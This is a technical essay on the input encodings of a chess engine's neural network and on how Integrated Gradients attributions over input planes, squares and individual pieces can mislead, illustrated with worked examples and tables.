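Czech and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the new planes are useful by training networks with the old and new encodings, using three random seeds for each. The value loss fell from 0.4448 ± 0.0007 to 0.4371 ± 0.0002 with the new encoding, a drop of 1.7% and more than ten times the spread between seeds. If value loss is the mean squared error defined by the paper's formula, the typical gap between predicted and actual results shrank from 0.667 to 0.661. Most of this gap would remain even for an excellent evaluator, because no one can tell from a position alone how two people will finish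 the game.

Move prediction accuracy rose from 58.63% to 58.67%, well within the spread, and the combined loss fell from 1.1918 to 1.1901, also within the spread. The paper nonetheless credits the new planes with improving both the policy and the value, but only the improvement in value is clear from these numbers.

Although about 3% slower, the network with the new planes was 96.7 ± 30.4 Elo stronger in games, which corresponds to an expected score of 64%. The two networks predict moves about equally well, so the gain most likely comes from its better evaluations. Because the tree search relies on these evaluations, even a slight improvement can change which move the engine plays.

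When the team tested the new value head separately, it reduced the value loss from 0.4406 to 0.4356 and added 33.2 ± 19.0 Elo. The often-quoted gain of 180 Elo comes from both changes together, not the new planes alone, and was measured on a different network, the team's reimplementation of AlphaZero. The separate gains add up to about 130 Elo, but they need not match the combined gain, because the networks differ and the two changes may reinforce each other. The combined gain was smaller in two chess variants, crazyhouse and atomic chess, than in ordinary chess.

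An earlier match showed a smaller gain. In *CrazyAra, ClassicAra, MultiAra 0.9.5 release*, Czech (2021) reported that a version of the engine with new inputs and the new value head gained 44.83 ± 20.54 Elo over its predecessor, with 202 wins, 273 draws and 125 losses in 600 games. He attributed most of the gain to the inputs. The networks had the same training data and settings, but the engines played at about a quarter of a second per move. The inputs also have a different version number from those in the paper, so the planes may not be identical.

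The new version may also have played below its strength. According to CrazyAra, a later release fixed an error that had weakened every version from 0.9.5 onwards by about 30 Elo. The 2021 match compared version 0.9.5 with version 0.9.4, so the error could have affected only the newer engine.

| Change | Network | Value loss | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 planes to 52 planes | Convolutional, 18 blocks | 0.4448 to 0.4371 | 96.7 ± 30.4 |
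| Single-number value head to win, draw, loss and game length | Not named | 0.4406 to 0.4356 | 33.2 ± 19.0 |
| Both | Reimplementation of AlphaZero | Not given | About 180 |
| Both, in the 2021 release | Earlier version of the engine's network | Not given | 44.83 ± 20.54 |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a single plane. The change from 39 planes to 52 added 15 and removed two at the same time. Most of the 96.7 Elo gain might come from the masks or from the material counts, and part of it might come from removing the colour and the move number. The attributions can't show how to divide the gain among the planes, because they measure contributions to the predicted win probability rather than to Elo.

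### Attribution and retraining

Retraining without a plane measures how much worse a network performs when it can learn to compensate for the missing plane. Attribution measures how much a trained network's output depends on the plane, compared with the baseline. The two methods can give completely different results when one plane duplicates information in others, as most of the new planes do.

The masks are the clearest case. The mask of P1's pieces is exactly the sum of P1's six piece planes, since it holds a 1 wherever one of them does. Suppose a very simple evaluator adds 0.10 to the value for a rook on a certain square. It could get 0.08 from the rook plane and 0.02 from the mask, or 0.01 from the rook plane and 0.09 from the mask. The evaluation is the same, but with an all-zero baseline the mask's attribution is 0.02 in the first version and 0.09 in the second. If the evaluator were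 retrained without the mask, the rook plane would supply the full 0.10.

A deep network has the same freedom in its first layer, which computes weighted sums of the planes. Raising a weight of the mask and lowering the matching weight of all six piece planes by the same amount changes no output on any real board. On an occupied square the two changes cancel, and on an empty square the affected entries are all zero. The outputs also stay the same at the average baseline and along the line from there to the position, because the mask still equals the sum of the piece planes. But the change moves credit between the piece planes and the mask. This does not violate implementation invariance, because the two networks differ on impossible inputs, where the mask does not equal that sum.

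Training is likely to settle this choice in the mask's favour. The training objective that Czech and colleagues use includes a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which makes it cheaper to put a shared effect into one weight than into six. Suppose that each of the six piece types should contribute the same amount, e, at some square. Without the mask, each piece plane needs a weight of e, and the penalty is proportional to 6e². With the mask, the cheapest solution gives it a weight of 6e/7 and leaves e/7 for each piece plane:

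(6e/7)² + 6(e/7)² = 6e²/7

The penalty is only a seventh as large, and the mask accounts for six sevenths of the effect. If the piece types contribute different amounts, the mask accounts for six sevenths of their average and the piece planes supply the differences. This calculation covers only one set of first-layer weights and leaves out everything else in training. But it gives a reason to expect large attributions for the masks even if they don't make the engine stronger, so the fact that they rank first among the new planes is weak evidence that they are the most useful.

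An input with a small average attribution can also be useful. The flag for opposite-coloured bishops is zero in most positions, so its average attribution over a large collection of games will be small. It could still be valuable in the few endgames where it applies, and anyone deciding whether to keep it would have to test it there.

Retraining also has limits. If two planes contain the same information, removing either one does not hurt performance, so a researcher who tests them one at a time might conclude that neither matters, even though removing both could hurt it badly. Retraining also cannot explain why a particular network gave a particular position −0.23, because the retrained network is a different one and may evaluate the position differently.

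Retraining is the right experiment for finding out which planes improve play. To measure the masks' contribution, the team would need to train a network on the other 50 planes and play it against the full version. The paper does not include this comparison.

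## What does an average over a plane measure?

The dataset-wide charts by Czech and colleagues average attributions over many positions and also use the average position as the baseline. Each choice is common, but together they remove most of what a reader would expect the bars to show, because an input's deviations from its mean sum to zero. The results below follow arithmetically from the Integrated Gradients formula. The paper does not report them, and nobody has measured how large the effects are in its networks.

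### Averaging against the average position

Call the mean input μ. By completeness, the attributions in one position add up to f(x) − f(μ). Averaging this over the same positions that went into μ gives

sum of all channel averages = E[f(x)] − f(μ)

where E stands for the mean over positions. The right-hand side is the average evaluation minus the evaluation of the average position. The bars in such a chart divide up this gap, which may be small even if the individual evaluations are large.

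In a linear evaluator, f = b + Σ w_i x_i, the gap is zero because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. Each plane's attribution also averages zero. The gradient for entry i is w_i everywhere, so the entry's attribution is w_i(x_i − μ_i), which averages zero because μ_i is the mean of x_i.

A hypothetical evaluator, f = 0.6x, has one input, x, which is 1 in half of the positions and 0 in the other half. With a baseline of 0.5, the attribution to x is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.3 when x is 1 and −0.3 when x is 0. The signed mean is 0 and the mean absolute value is 0.3. Reducing the weight from 0.6 to 0.006 would reduce the mean absolute value to 0.003 but leave the signed mean at 0.

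The cancellation also occurs with SHAP. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) shows that in a linear model with independent features, a SHAP attribution depends only on how far the feature is from its mean. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* gives an example from Lorenz-63, a chaotic system with three variables. With the mean state as baseline, all three variables show little importance around the centre of the system's range.

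A real chess network is not linear, so its channel averages can differ from zero. Let g_i be the average gradient of entry i along the line from μ to a given position. The entry's attribution is (x_i − μ_i)g_i, and its mean over all positions is

E[IG_i] = E[(x_i − μ_i)g_i] = Cov(x_i, g_i)

This is the covariance between the entry and its own gradient, so it does not include the piece's usual effect. It is positive if the piece tends to be on the square when the gradient is higher than usual, and negative if the piece tends to be there when the gradient is lower.

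The sign of the average can therefore be the opposite of the piece's effect. In the toy evaluator tanh(0.9q − 0.5r), consider only positions without the enemy rook, half of which contain the mover's queen. The queen always helps the mover, raising the evaluation from 0 to 0.716. At the baseline of half a queen, the evaluation is 0.422, so the queen entry receives +0.294 when the queen is present and −0.422 when it is absent. The average is −0.064 because the curve flattens, so raising q from 0.5 to 1 adds less than raising it from 0 to 0.5.

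Czech and colleagues say the mix of positive and negative bars in their charts supports the assumption that more enemy pieces are bad for the player to move. The assumption is surely right, but with this baseline the signs of the averages cannot confirm it.

The cancellation is exact only if the researcher averages over the same positions that produced μ. With a different sample, a linear effect leaves a remainder of w times the difference between the two means. For example, if x is 1 in 55% of the sampled positions but in 50% of those that produced μ, the evaluator 0.6x gives an average attribution of +0.03. A random sample of 100 positions would typically leave a remainder of about this size, and a sample of 10,000 would leave about a tenth as much. The remainders would be larger if many positions came from the same games, because neighbouring positions are similar. Part of a bar's height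 may therefore come from the choice of positions.

### The checkerboard and the king

If the program writes the same checkerboard pattern whichever side is to move, the checkerboard plane always equals its own mean, so its attribution against the baseline μ is exactly zero.

The network may rely on the checkerboard plane even when that plane receives no attribution. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every square, and the checkerboard makes it easy to distinguish light squares from dark ones. Suppose an evaluator gives a bonus of 0.4 for a bishop on a certain light square, computed as 0.4 × b × c, where b is the bishop entry and c is the checkerboard entry, which is always 1 there. Blanking the checkerboard would remove the bonus. Against the mean baseline, however, the bishop plane receives all of the attribution, 0.4(b − μ_b). With an all-zero baseline and the bishop on its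 square, each plane would receive 0.2.

The checkerboard's low rank in the dataset-wide chart is therefore not evidence that the network ignores it. If all the games are ordinary chess, the Chess960 flag must also have a bar of zero, but for a different reason. It is blank in every position, so the network has nothing to use. The chart cannot distinguish the two cases.

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several meanings of "irrelevant". A feature is functionally irrelevant if the model's output never depends on it, and statistically irrelevant if it carries no information about the outcome. It is irrelevant to prediction if the best model without it predicts at least as well as the best model with it. The checkerboard is statistically irrelevant, since a pattern that never changes can't help predict who will win. But a network's output may still depend on it,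 and a small convolutional network might predict worse without it.

The king plane does vary, but it always contains exactly one king. Suppose the mover's king stands on g1 in 60% of positions and on e1 in the other 40%, and a linear evaluator adds 0.05 for g1 and subtracts 0.15 for e1. On average, the king's placement contributes −0.03. The channel total is the contribution of the actual square minus this average, +0.08 for g1 and −0.12 for e1. Averaged over all positions, it is

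0.6 × 0.08 − 0.4 × 0.12 = 0

Moving the king from one square to the other changes the evaluation by 0.20, but the plane's bar has zero height. Credit for the king's placement cancels only across positions. The king's presence gets no credit even in a single position, because adding 1 to the value of a king on every square would raise the actual and average contributions equally.

An all-zero baseline gives credit for the king's presence, but the amount is arbitrary. If the evaluator added 1 for a king on any square and subtracted 1 from its constant term b, its evaluation of every board with a king would stay the same, but the king plane's attribution would rise by 1 in every position. Training on real games cannot determine the amount, because every position in them has a king.

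### Common pieces and valuable pieces

With an all-zero baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes to each input entry of a linear evaluator its weight times its value, w_i x_i. The channel average is therefore the weight times the average number of such pieces on the board. If the mover has six pawns on average and each is worth 0.1, the pawn plane averages 0.60. If the mover has a queen worth 0.5 in 60% of positions, the queen plane averages 0.30. The pawn plane's bar is twice as high even though one queen is worth five pawns.

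Switching to the mean baseline and taking absolute values reverses the order. A single piece with weight w that is present in a fraction p of positions has an attribution of w(1 − p) when present and −wp when absent, so its mean absolute attribution is 2wp(1 − p). For the queen, this is 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If positions are equally likely to have four, five, six, seven or eight pawns, the count differs from the mean of six by 1.2 on average, so the pawn plane gets 0.12. The table adds a flag that is worth as much as the queen but applies in only 2% of positions.

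| Plane | Effect of one piece or flag | Average, zero baseline | Signed average, mean baseline | Absolute average, mean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawns, six on average | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Queen, in 60% of positions | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Rare flag, in 2% of positions | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |

All three averages describe the same evaluator on the same positions. The average against the zero baseline measures a plane's total contribution, and the absolute average against the mean measures how much the plane's variation moves the evaluation, but neither gives the value of a piece. If the mover had exactly six pawns in every position, the absolute average against the mean would be zero for the mover's pawn plane.

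### Signed averages, absolute averages and spread

*Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) compares two ways to score input channels over a dataset. One averages the attributions and then takes the absolute value, which gives less weight to features whose attributions vary in sign. The other takes absolute values before averaging, which finds the most active features regardless of sign. The paper treats mixed signs as a mark of uncertainty about a feature's role. With a mean baseline, however, even a feature with a constant effect, such as x in the evaluator 0.6x, has mixed signs, because its value is sometimes above its mean and sometimes below. Absolute averages are therefore better for the chess planes. The averages in the table use the absolute value of each channel's total, so attributions to pieces on the same plane can still cancel within a position.

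An absolute average can also mislead. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten developers and found that all ranked features by mean absolute attribution, although some knew that this misses features that are rare but powerful. They also tried three other summaries: the range between the lowest and highest attributions, the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles, and how often a feature is among the top three. In a model that predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, capital loss ranks eighth by mean absolute value but second by range. Capital gain ranks third by mean absolute value but is among the top three features for only 20% of people.

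The rare flag in the chess example would stand out in the same way. Its absolute average is a twelfth of the queen's, but its attributions have the same range, 0.5. The 5th-to-95th-percentile range would miss the flag because it applies in only 2% of positions. The full range, or an average over only the positions where the flag applies, would be more useful for planes like the opposite-coloured bishops plane.

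Averaging separately over positions with and without a feature also recovers information lost in the signed mean. In the evaluator 0.6x, the two averages are +0.3 and −0.3, and their difference is the weight, 0.6. For the king, the difference between g1 and e1 is 0.20, and for the queen in the tanh example it is 0.716, the queen's full effect. In a real network, the difference would only approximate the piece's effect, because positions with and without queens differ in many other ways.

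### The same fact in several planes

Absolute averages don't solve the problem of duplicated information. With an all-zero baseline, shifting weight between a mask and the piece planes it sums can even reverse the sign of a piece's credit.

An evaluator might count the mover's material in the traditional units: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook, 9 for a queen and 0 for the king. If we add the mask and choose the weights that give the same evaluation with the smallest sum of squares, as the training penalty encourages, the mask receives a weight of 3 (the sum of the six piece weights divided by seven) and every piece plane's weight falls by 3. The sum of squares drops from 125 to 62. The table gives the attributions for the starting position, with an empty board as the baseline.

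| Plane | Weight without mask | Attribution without mask | Weight with mask | Attribution with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawns | 1 | 8 | −2 | −16 |
| Knights | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Bishops | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Rooks | 5 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Queen | 9 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| King | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Mask | none | none | 3 | 48 |
| Sum | | 39 | | 39 |

Both evaluators count a pawn as +1, but in the one with the mask, this is the sum of −2 through the pawn's own plane and +3 through the mask. A chart of that second evaluator would therefore seem to show that pawns hurt the mover and that knights don't matter. These exact numbers would not carry over to a deep network, which has many more weights and can also get the same information from the material counts. But the sign of a piece plane's bar is still unreliable whenever the input also contains a mask.

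Implementation invariance still holds, because the two evaluators differ on inputs that no game could produce. For an input with a rook in the rook plane and nothing in the mask, the first evaluator outputs 5 and the second outputs 2.

The straight line from an empty board to a real one never passes through such inputs, but they still matter because the gradient for a rook entry measures the effect of changing that entry without changing the mask. More generally, *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) shows that two models can agree on all the data and have very different gradient-based explanations.

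Inputs that are nearly duplicates can also cause problems. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that one nearly determines another. It estimates that the ranking of two features with a correlation of 0.7 or less is stable if their true effects differ by at least 15%. At 0.9, one effect must be nearly twice the other, and from 0.95 upwards the ranking is almost completely unstable. When the mover has a piece on a2, it is usually a pawn, so the mask and the pawn plane are probably close to that level of correlation there.

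The combined attribution of the mask and the six piece planes is much more reliable than the division among them. In the example, the total is 39 either way. Any two networks give the same total if they agree on all boards, including fractional ones, where the mask equals the sum of the piece planes. When all seven planes change together along the line, the mask equals that sum at every point, so inputs that break this relation do not affect the total.

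The material counts and differences are also sums of piece entries, apart from scaling. A total that is robust to these duplicates as well must include 24 planes: both players' piece planes and masks, the five counts and the five differences. However, this total merges the mover's pieces with the opponent's, and it cannot show whether the masks or the counts matter more.

### Uses of a channel average, and what to report with it

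A channel average can support the claim that a network uses a new plane. Integrated Gradients assigns zero attribution to an entry that never affects the output, so a plane with a nonzero attribution in even one position must affect the output somewhere. Unless they come from numerical error, the visible bars for the two masks show that the network's output depends on those masks. However, a plane can affect the output without having a visible bar, as the checkerboard shows.

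Channel averages can also help compare networks if the positions, baseline and averaging method are the same. A comparison of the old and new encodings should set the 12 old piece planes against the new group of 24, because the new network can get the same information from any of those 24. If only the pawn planes are compared, a shift of credit to the mask could look like a change in how the network values pawns.

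Comparing the three networks that Czech and colleagues trained for each encoding would show how arbitrary the division of credit is. If the mask's attribution varied widely among them while the group total stayed steady, the mask's rank among the new planes would depend largely on the training run. The comparison requires reporting each network's attributions separately. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) proves that the average of several networks' IG attributions equals the attributions of a single network that averages their outputs, so an average over seeds would hide the disagreement.

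*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) proposes a reporting checklist that covers most of the other missing details. Researchers should state which output they explain, how they group the features, whether the numbers are signed or absolute, which baseline they use, how many integration steps they take and how much the results vary. Sarpong and Commey consider dependence on the baseline a flaw only if researchers leave the baseline unnamed or present their result as the only correct one. For the chess planes, the most useful additions would be the absolute averages, their spread and the network's value at the mean input. Nobody has reported this last value, which determines the gap that the signed bars add up to.

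Using several baselines would also help with absolute averages, but not with signed ones. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) describes expected gradients, which draws many baselines from the training data and averages the resulting attributions. In chess, each baseline would be a real position instead of a blend, although the lines between positions would still contain fractional pieces. However, swapping a position and its baseline reverses the sign of every attribution. If both come from the same collection of positions, each pair occurs equally often in both orders, so every plane's signed average is exactly zero for any network. The absolute averages remain informative, except for planes that never change.

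Testing a plane that never changes, such as the checkerboard, requires retraining the network instead. Comparing the original network with one trained without the checkerboard would show whether the plane improves the evaluation.

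## Why does a channel total not say which piece matters?

With better averages and baselines, the charts by Czech and colleagues would still have one bar per plane and none for any particular piece. This is Spinnato's main criticism. Reviewing earlier work, Spinnato describes the attributions as focusing on feature channels, "aggregated across datasets", and calls them "coarse in resolution". Spinnato's method gives each piece in a single position its own attribution.

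Integrated Gradients gives every input entry its own attribution, so a position in the 52-plane encoding has 3,328 attributions. The dataset-wide charts are coarser because researchers sum each plane over its 64 squares, leaving 52 totals per position, and then average those totals over 10,000 positions. Together, these steps reduce about 33 million attributions to 52 numbers. Researchers take both steps after computing the gradients and could skip either one.

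### Two rooks in one plane

Suppose the mover has rooks on a1 and e1, and the baseline is all zeros. In one position, the rook on e1 controls an open file and receives an attribution of +0.30, while the rook on a1 blocks other pieces and receives −0.10. In another position, each rook receives +0.10. The rook channel's total is +0.20 in both positions, although one of the rooks in the first position hurts the mover.

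Taking absolute values before summing helps here, because the totals become 0.40 and 0.20. But two rooks with +0.10 each would still have the same total as a pair with +0.15 and +0.05, and no total shows which rook is better.

With a mean baseline, squares without a rook also contribute to the rook channel's total. Suppose an evaluator adds 0.20 for a rook on a1 and 0.30 for a rook on d1, and the mover has a rook on a1 in 40% of positions and on d1 in 10%. If the mover's only rook is on d1, that square receives 0.30 × 0.9 = +0.27, and the empty a1 square receives 0.20 × (−0.4) = −0.08. Their sum, +0.19, combines positive credit for the rook on d1 with negative credit for the absence of one on a1.

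A completeness check does not detect the detail lost when attributions are summed. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) notes that summing attributions within groups preserves the overall total as long as the groups don't overlap and together cover every input. Grouping by plane and grouping by square both meet these conditions.

The channel total hides more detail in some positions than in others. If a plane holds only one piece and the baseline is all zeros, the total is the attribution of that piece's own entry. In the Miller–Saidy endgame, each king and each bishop has its own plane, so the plane chart for the 39-plane network separates four of the six pieces. The other two, Black's pawns on c5 and g3, share a plane. In the starting position, only four of the 32 pieces, the kings and queens, have their own planes.

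Dividing a total by the number of pieces doesn't recover the lost detail either. lczerolens' *Piece Value Estimation Using LRP*, a tutorial for a software library that analyses Leela's networks, takes this approach on 512 positions. Despite its title, which refers to another attribution method, it uses plain gradients. It ignores the empty squares in each piece plane, divides the plane's sum by the number of pieces, averages over the positions that contain such a piece, and subtracts the opponent's figure from the mover's. It then scales the results so that a pawn is worth 1:

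| Piece | Weaker network | Stronger network |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 2.87 | 1.20 |
| Bishop | 3.06 | 1.02 |
| Rook | 4.45 | 1.77 |
| Queen | 6.68 | 1.65 |

This removes the advantage pawns get in a raw total from being more numerous. The weaker network's figures are also fairly close to the textbook values of 3, 3, 5 and 9. The stronger network surely doesn't play as if a queen were worth less than a rook, so its figures probably reflect the limits of plain gradients, which measure the effect of tiny changes rather than of removing a piece. In any case, two rooks with +0.30 and −0.10 average +0.10, the same as two rooks with +0.10 each.

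Averaging over positions also hides exceptions. In the slides for their 2024 conference talk, Czech and colleagues report that the mover's piece planes have positive attributions and the opponent's have negative ones, except for the king. This pattern makes sense overall, but individual pieces can break it. In the position from Monroe and Chalmers, for example, White's pawn on b2 helps Black by trapping White's own rook.

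### One piece in several planes

A channel total also leaves out part of a piece's influence, because the encoding records the same piece in several planes. Suppose the opponent has just moved a rook to e8, giving check. In the 52-plane encoding, this rook affects one entry in each of five planes: the opponent's rooks, the opponent's mask, the checking pieces, the square the latest move left and the square it reached. It also affects all 64 entries of the rook difference plane, which makes 69 entries in six planes.

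The same is true of the engine in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which also has 52 input planes, including a mask of the mover's pieces and a flag for opposite-coloured bishops that fills all 64 squares.

The next table shows made-up attributions, relative to an all-zero baseline, for a mover with a king and two rooks. It omits planes with zero attribution.

| Plane | a1 (rook) | e1 (rook) | Other 62 squares | Channel total |
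|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mover's rooks | −0.10 | +0.30 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Mover's mask | +0.04 | +0.06 | +0.02 | +0.12 |
| Mover's rook count | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.62 | +0.64 |
| Total for the square | −0.05 | +0.37 | +0.64 | +0.96 |

The rook count has by far the highest channel total, all of it due to the two rooks, but the plane doesn't show how to divide it between them. Most of the plane's credit is on squares without a rook. The square totals alone make the rook on a1 look slightly harmful, but if the two rooks shared the rook count's credit equally, the rook on a1 would have −0.10 + 0.04 + 0.32 = +0.26.

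Sharing equally is a choice, which the next section discusses. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* proposes rescaling attributions to keep their sum correct when groups overlap or leave inputs out. But rescaling cannot determine how much of a shared count belongs to each rook.

In the Miller–Saidy endgame, White's bishop raises the bishop difference by one and Black's lowers it by one, so the bishop-difference plane is 0 on every square. With an all-zero baseline, the plane's attribution must therefore be zero, even though removing either bishop would change all 64 entries. The flag for opposite-coloured bishops is 1 only because both bishops are on the board, so there is no reason to credit one bishop more than the other for the flag's attribution.

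### The square maps

Spinnato's criticism leaves out a finer analysis in the same study. For two endgames with opposite-coloured bishops, Czech and colleagues computed attributions for each position separately, against an all-zero baseline. For each network, they showed the results as a chart with one bar per plane and as a map with one colour per square.

The omission is understandable because Spinnato cites the conference version of the paper, and these endgames appear only in the appendix of a separate full version. But the maps show that the study did produce attributions specific to one position and tied to squares.

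The second endgame is from Kotov–Botvinnik (1955). Black is to move and wins by sacrificing two pawns to create a new passed pawn, one that no enemy pawn can stop. The entry counts in the table follow from the encodings, assuming the networks received only the position and no game record.

| | Miller–Saidy | Kotov–Botvinnik |
|---|---|---|
| To move, and correct result | White, draw | Black, win for Black |
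| Value, default network | −0.4940 | 0.4053 |
| Value, FX network | −0.2304 | 0.4225 |
| Pieces on the board | 6 | 11 |
| Default encoding: nonzero piece entries | 6 | 11 |
| Default encoding: other nonzero entries | 128 | 64 |
| FX encoding: nonzero piece and mask entries | 12 | 22 |
| FX encoding: other nonzero entries | 224 | 288 |

The maps have a colour scale from −1 to +1 and no printed numbers. Czech and colleagues label them a spatial average of feature importance, but in the text they discuss the networks' values and do not interpret any square.

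The maps probably show sums over the 39 planes, or averages that the team rescaled. If the bars in the plane charts are means over 64 squares, as completeness implies, no plane in the default network's charts can have a total above about 1.28. Even if White's bishop on f1 received all of that, averaging over the planes would leave only 0.03 at f1, which would be almost invisible on a scale from −1 to +1. If the team rescaled each map separately, the same colour could represent different amounts in the two networks.

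Summing across planes at each square has one advantage over summing over each plane. A piece's entries in its own plane and in the mask are at the same square, so a square map adds them together. In the earlier example with textbook piece values, a pawn had −2 in the pawn plane and +3 in the mask. A plane chart would make the pawn plane look harmful, while a square map would show the correct +1 at each pawn's square.

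However, a square map also includes credit that doesn't come from a piece on that square. In the default network's map of Miller–Saidy, any colour on an empty square must come from the two broadcast planes that hold the side to move and the move number. The FX network's map sums credit from the pawn difference, the bishop count, the opposite-coloured-bishops flag and, on half the squares, the checkerboard.

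Some of this credit should go to specific pieces. Suppose Black has two pawns and White has none, and the pawn difference receives −0.32 in total, spread evenly at −0.005 per square. Only −0.01 of that is on c5 and g3, where the pawns stand. The other 97% is on squares without a pawn, where it looks like a faint background tint. The spread can also be uneven, because the same number can have different gradients at different squares. An empty square may therefore stand out on the map even though nothing about that square matters.

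Attributions with opposite signs can also cancel. If Black's pawn on c5 received −0.10 through its own entries and the broadcast planes contributed +0.10 at c5, the map would show nothing there. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports similar cancellation in image classifiers, where signed maps can hide pixels that are shown to affect the output. Using signs in the paper's method made the maps match the objects in the pictures better but lowered their fidelity and stability scores. In chess, an unsigned map would show which squares matter but not which player they favour, so it would be best to publish both signed and unsigned maps.

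lczerolens' *Visualise Heatmaps* averages over planes in a way that loses even more. It computes the gradients of a network's win probability and averages them over the 12 piece planes at each square. In its example position, White is to move and has a knight on f3. Only one of the 12 gradients at f3 is for a white knight, and the other 11 measure what would happen if a bit of some absent piece were added there. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline avoids this, because an entry for an absent piece always receives zero.

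Cancellation can even happen within a single entry, so keeping all 3,328 attributions would not remove it completely. An input can receive zero from Integrated Gradients although the model uses it, if its gradient is positive on part of the path and negative on the rest. Suppose that a pawn p is worth 0.1 and a rook r is worth 0.5, but the pawn blocks the rook, which costs 0.2:

f = 0.1p + 0.5r − 0.2pr

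With both pieces on the board, the evaluation f is 0.4. Along the straight line from an empty board to this position, the pawn's gradient falls steadily from +0.1 to −0.1. Its average is zero, so the pawn receives no attribution and the rook receives the whole 0.4. Yet removing the pawn would raise the evaluation to 0.5, and a player would want to know that.

A plane chart and a square map of the same position are like the row and column totals of a table with 52 rows and 64 columns. Publishing the full table would show more than either set of totals, and the team must have had it to draw the figures.

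### Twenty bishop endgames

Czech and colleagues chose the two endgames from a set of 20 with opposite-coloured bishops, which they took from Wikipedia. They evaluated all 20 with both networks. The value should be close to 0 in a drawn position and close to +1 or −1 in a won or lost one.

| Positions | Mean absolute value, default network | Mean absolute value, FX network | Positions that FX evaluates better |
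|---|---|---|---|
| 15 draws | 0.4472 | 0.3988 | 8 |
| 5 decisive positions | 0.5192 | 0.5186 | 3 |

The paper concludes that the piece masks and the new value head together significantly improve the evaluation of these endgames, but the evidence for this is weak. If the positions are treated as a random sample, the average improvement on the draws is 0.048 with a standard error of about 0.035, so it could easily be chance. The FX network does worse on seven of the 15 draws. Miller–Saidy, the drawn position with a published map, shows the largest improvement of all, from 0.4940 to 0.2304. Without it, the average improvement on draws is 0.033.

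The FX network also doesn't distinguish draws from wins very well. It evaluates one drawn position at 0.8562, and it gives eight of the draws a larger absolute value than the 0.4225 it gives the won position from Kotov–Botvinnik. Part of this may not be a fault, because the networks learned to predict the results of games between people, and people do lose drawn endgames. White even resigned one in Miller–Saidy.

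Two of the 20 positions differ only in the square of one white pawn. White, to move, has a king on d5, a bishop on h5 and a pawn on c6, and Black has a king on c7 and a bishop on e7. The position is a draw if White's other pawn is on e5 and a win for White if it is on f5. The default network evaluates the draw at 0.3332 and the win at 0.4072, and the FX network evaluates them at 0.2025 and 0.3321. The FX network rates both positions lower but separates them more, by 0.130 instead of 0.074.

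Moving this pawn changes only two entries in the pawn plane and, in the FX encoding, two more in the mask. The material counts stay the same. The correct result therefore depends on where this pawn stands, but the pawn plane's total combines it with the pawn on c6. Square maps of the two positions would at least show the two pawns separately, but the paper has no maps for this pair.

The table compares only the networks' final values, so it cannot show whether the published maps are right. A map could perfectly explain the default network's mistaken value of −0.4940, and a map of a more accurate value could attribute that value to the wrong squares. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the new planes, because the FX network has a different value head.

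## Can Integrated Gradients credit individual pieces?

Integrated Gradients (IG) can credit individual pieces if its inputs are pieces instead of plane entries. A brief search found no published study that does this for a chess evaluator. The closest work either removes pieces, as Spinnato does, or colours the board by gradients. Applying IG to pieces needs only the IG formula and a rule for filling in the planes when pieces are partly present.

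### One variable per piece

Give every piece except the two kings a presence, t_i, which is 1 when the piece is on the board and 0 when it isn't. An encoder, E, fills in all the planes from these presences, and the network, f, evaluates them. The function to explain is

g(t) = f(E(t))

It has one input per piece, so 30 in the starting position and four in the Miller–Saidy endgame. The baseline sets every presence to 0, which leaves a board with only the kings. The calculation then goes as follows:

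1. Choose a number of steps, m, and set all presences to k/m, for k = 1 to m.
2. At each step, build the planes with E and evaluate them with f.
3. Run backpropagation through the network and on through the encoder, to get the gradient of g with respect to each presence.
4. Average each piece's m gradients. This average is its attribution, because its presence has moved by exactly 1.
5. Compare the sum of the attributions with f(position) − f(kings only).

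In symbols, the attribution of piece i is

A_i = ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂t_i (α, …, α) dα

and completeness gives

Σ A_i = f(position) − f(kings only)

One backward pass per step covers all the pieces, so 100 steps cost 100 passes whether the board holds four pieces or 30.

Piece attributions also avoid the problem of duplicated planes. A pawn's presence controls its entries in both the pawn plane and the mask, so shifting weight between the two planes doesn't change the pawn's attribution. In the earlier evaluator with textbook piece values, each pawn gets −2 + 3 = +1, the same as without the mask. Any two networks that give the same output on every board E can produce, including boards with fractional pieces, have the same piece attributions.

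### Which entries belong to which piece

For many planes, regrouping the ordinary entry attributions gives the same answer as differentiating through an encoder. In image recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues similarly combine the attributions of a pixel's colour values before drawing the result. A chess piece needs a more careful rule because some of its entries are on other squares and are shared with other pieces.

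Regrouping works when each entry depends linearly on the presences:

x_k = b_k + Σ_i c_ki t_i

Here b_k is the entry's value on the kings-only board, and c_ki is the amount that piece i adds to that value. For a piece plane or a mask, c_ki is 1 at the piece's square. For a material count, c_ki is the same scaled amount on all 64 squares, and for a material difference, it is positive for the mover's pieces and negative for the opponent's.

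As all presences rise together, such entries move in a straight line from the kings-only board to the position, which is the line that ordinary IG follows with that baseline. If G_k is the average gradient of entry k along the line, then

IG_k = (Σ_i c_ki) G_k

A_i = Σ_k c_ki G_k

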